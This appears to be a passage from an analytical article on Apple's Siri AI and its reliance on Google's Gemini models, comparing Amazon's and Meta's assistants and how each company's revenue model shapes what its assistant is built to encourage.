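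Google has reasons beyond the fee to help a competitor. It rents Apple the chips that train the models and the data centres that run Cloud Pro. It also benefits whichever assistant iPhone owners prefer, because Apple pays it for its part in Siri and the Gemini app brings it customers directly. On Android, Gemini remains the built-in assistant. But under the agreement, Google does not receive people's messages, and its name does not appear on the screen. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson says Apple will "own that relationship with the consumer".

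McCracken asked whether Siri might conflict with Gemini Spark, Google's own personal agent. Sevilla thinks the two can coexist because Apple has insulated its product from Google's. They can, but Google still has some control over how good Siri gets. Apple refined most of its models on Gemini's outputs, and a model trained this way usually ends up somewhat weaker than the one it learns from. By the time Apple has trained, tested and released its own model, Google may have a better one in its app. Unless Apple adds something Gemini lacks, Siri's answers to general questions will tend to stay slightly behind Gemini's. The contract may set how soon Apple gets access to new Gemini versions, but neither company has disclosed that.

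### How easily Apple could leave Google

Apple's critics see the agreement as a sign of weakness. In April, Inside Retail reported that the delays to Siri and the reliance on Google had led some analysts to question Apple's strategy, although iPhone sales hadn't suffered. Harmon expects Apple's low spending on AI to "come back to bite it" in its consumer products. Sevilla, however, sees an advantage, since Apple learned what people want from AI without spending the billions its competitors did.

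*John Ternus na okładce magazynu TIME* (iMagazine, 2026) notes that Ternus discussed Gemini, and what Apple doesn't have to do itself, in his October interview with TIME. Apple has long bought important parts from competitors. Samsung, for example, has made iPhone screens for years while selling competing phones. Apple's reliance on Google is comparable only if Apple can switch suppliers, and whether it can differs for each thing Google provides.

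The finished models are the least at risk if the agreement ends. Apple has the files for the two on-device models and runs AFM 3 Cloud and the image model on its own servers, so all four would presumably keep working. The Next Web describes the models as Apple's and "the muscle and much of the infrastructure" as Google's.

Cloud Pro would be harder to move. Other cloud companies rent out Nvidia chips, but Apple would have to adapt the privacy protections it built with Google to another company's machines. Until Apple finished, Siri might have to do without its strongest model.

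Apple depends on Google most for its next generation of models. To train them, Apple needs a teacher model as strong as Gemini, and only a few labs have one. Each of those labs would be helping a competitor and could charge for it. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Apple had considered OpenAI and Anthropic before settling on Google. Apple has fewer options now because it and OpenAI are opponents in court. Apple could also train its own teacher, as it did in 2025, but the results were much weaker.

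Apple can therefore change supplier, though not quickly. Eight months passed between the January agreement and the release of Siri AI, and Apple and Google had been talking since the previous year. Google would be reluctant to antagonize the company that puts its search engine in front of iPhone owners, so a sudden break is unlikely. Apple would find it harder to resist a gradual price increase or a growing delay in getting the best models.

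### Amazon and Meta

Neither Amazon nor Meta controls a widely used phone operating system, so they have built their assistants around other devices and data. In 2025, Amazon launched Alexa+, a version of Alexa rebuilt on language models. It works mainly through speakers, screens and televisions in people's homes, and Amazon knows what its customers buy and which lamps and locks they have connected. Alexa+ can order groceries and book restaurant tables through partner companies, whereas Siri AI has no standard action for either. But Alexa can't read the texts on someone's iPhone, and few people take it with them when they go out.

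Amazon also partners with a competitor. Alexa+ uses Anthropic's Claude alongside Amazon's own models, and Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which sells its own assistant.

Meta has the strongest position in social data. It knows whom people follow and what holds their attention, and it owns apps that billions of people use to talk to one another, though encryption keeps it from reading their private WhatsApp messages by default. In September Mark Zuckerberg promoted Muse as a future peer of Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, an early success according to Inside Retail, let its AI see what the wearer sees without needing Apple's permission. But on phones and computers, Muse has to request access like any other app, as the argument over Full Disk Access showed.

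### Claude and Gemini in other developers' apps

Apple's developer tools also support its rivals' models. In 2026, Apple gave its Foundation Models framework an abstraction layer, which is a common set of commands that work with more than one model. According to The Next Web, a developer can replace Apple's model with Claude or Gemini without rewriting the app's code.

The developer of a hiking app that summarizes trail reviews, for example, can start with Apple's on-device model, which costs nothing per summary and works offline. If the summaries are poor, the developer can use the same instruction with Claude instead. Anthropic would presumably charge for each request, and the reviews would go to its servers rather than Apple's. Claude would work only inside that app, with the data the app already has, and would not become part of Siri.

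This openness suits Apple because developers who need a better model can get one without abandoning Apple's tools. A common interface also makes the models easy to swap, so no single AI company becomes indispensable to iPhone apps. Apple gives up little because it keeps the access that makes Siri different.

### What each business rewards

The companies earn money from their assistants in different ways, which affects what they want people to do with them. A simple formula shows how:

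profit per user = F + (r − c) × n

F is the fixed monthly income the company gets from a user, r is the extra income from each request, c is the cost of answering it, and n is the number of requests. Each additional request makes the company money if r is larger than c, and loses it money if r is zero.

| Company | Main income connected with the assistant | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Device sales, iCloud+ subscriptions | Loyalty to the iPhone, cheap answers |
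| OpenAI | Subscriptions, some advertising | Paid upgrades, frequent use by free users |
| Google | Advertising, subscriptions, cloud services | More searching, use of Google's other products |
| Meta | Advertising, planned cut of Muse's transactions | Time spent, purchases |
| Amazon | Shopping, Prime membership | Purchases, keeping Prime |

For Apple, r is close to zero. This fits Federighi's complaint that other chatbots chase engagement, and Ternus's statement in September that Siri AI is "not designed to be your friend" (Blake (2026), in *Apple CEO John Ternus Says Siri AI Is ‘Not Designed to Be*). But r is also close to zero for a ChatGPT Plus subscriber. If an answer costs OpenAI one cent (an invented figure), 2,000 questions use up the whole $20. Federighi's criticism applies better to Meta and to ChatGPT's free tier, where OpenAI began showing ads to some users in early 2026.

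The formula leaves out habit. People cancel subscriptions they rarely use, so OpenAI has a reason to get even its paying customers to come back often.

Every answer costs Apple money, so the company benefits from sending each question to the cheapest model that might handle it and from limiting how often people can use the expensive ones. Siri chooses the model without telling the user, so a person who gets a poor answer can't know whether a stronger model would have done better. ChatGPT's free users face a similar problem, but OpenAI has a reason to show them what its better models can do, because it wants them to pay.

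Meta's plan for Muse creates a different conflict of interest. If Meta earns a share of each transaction, it gains when the agent recommends a hotel that pays commission over a cheaper one that doesn't. Apple doesn't have this problem yet, but Sevilla expects it to add Apple Pay to Siri AI eventually, so Siri can buy tickets and make reservations. Apple already collects a small fee from banks when people use Apple Pay, so it would then have a financial interest in what Siri persuades people to buy.
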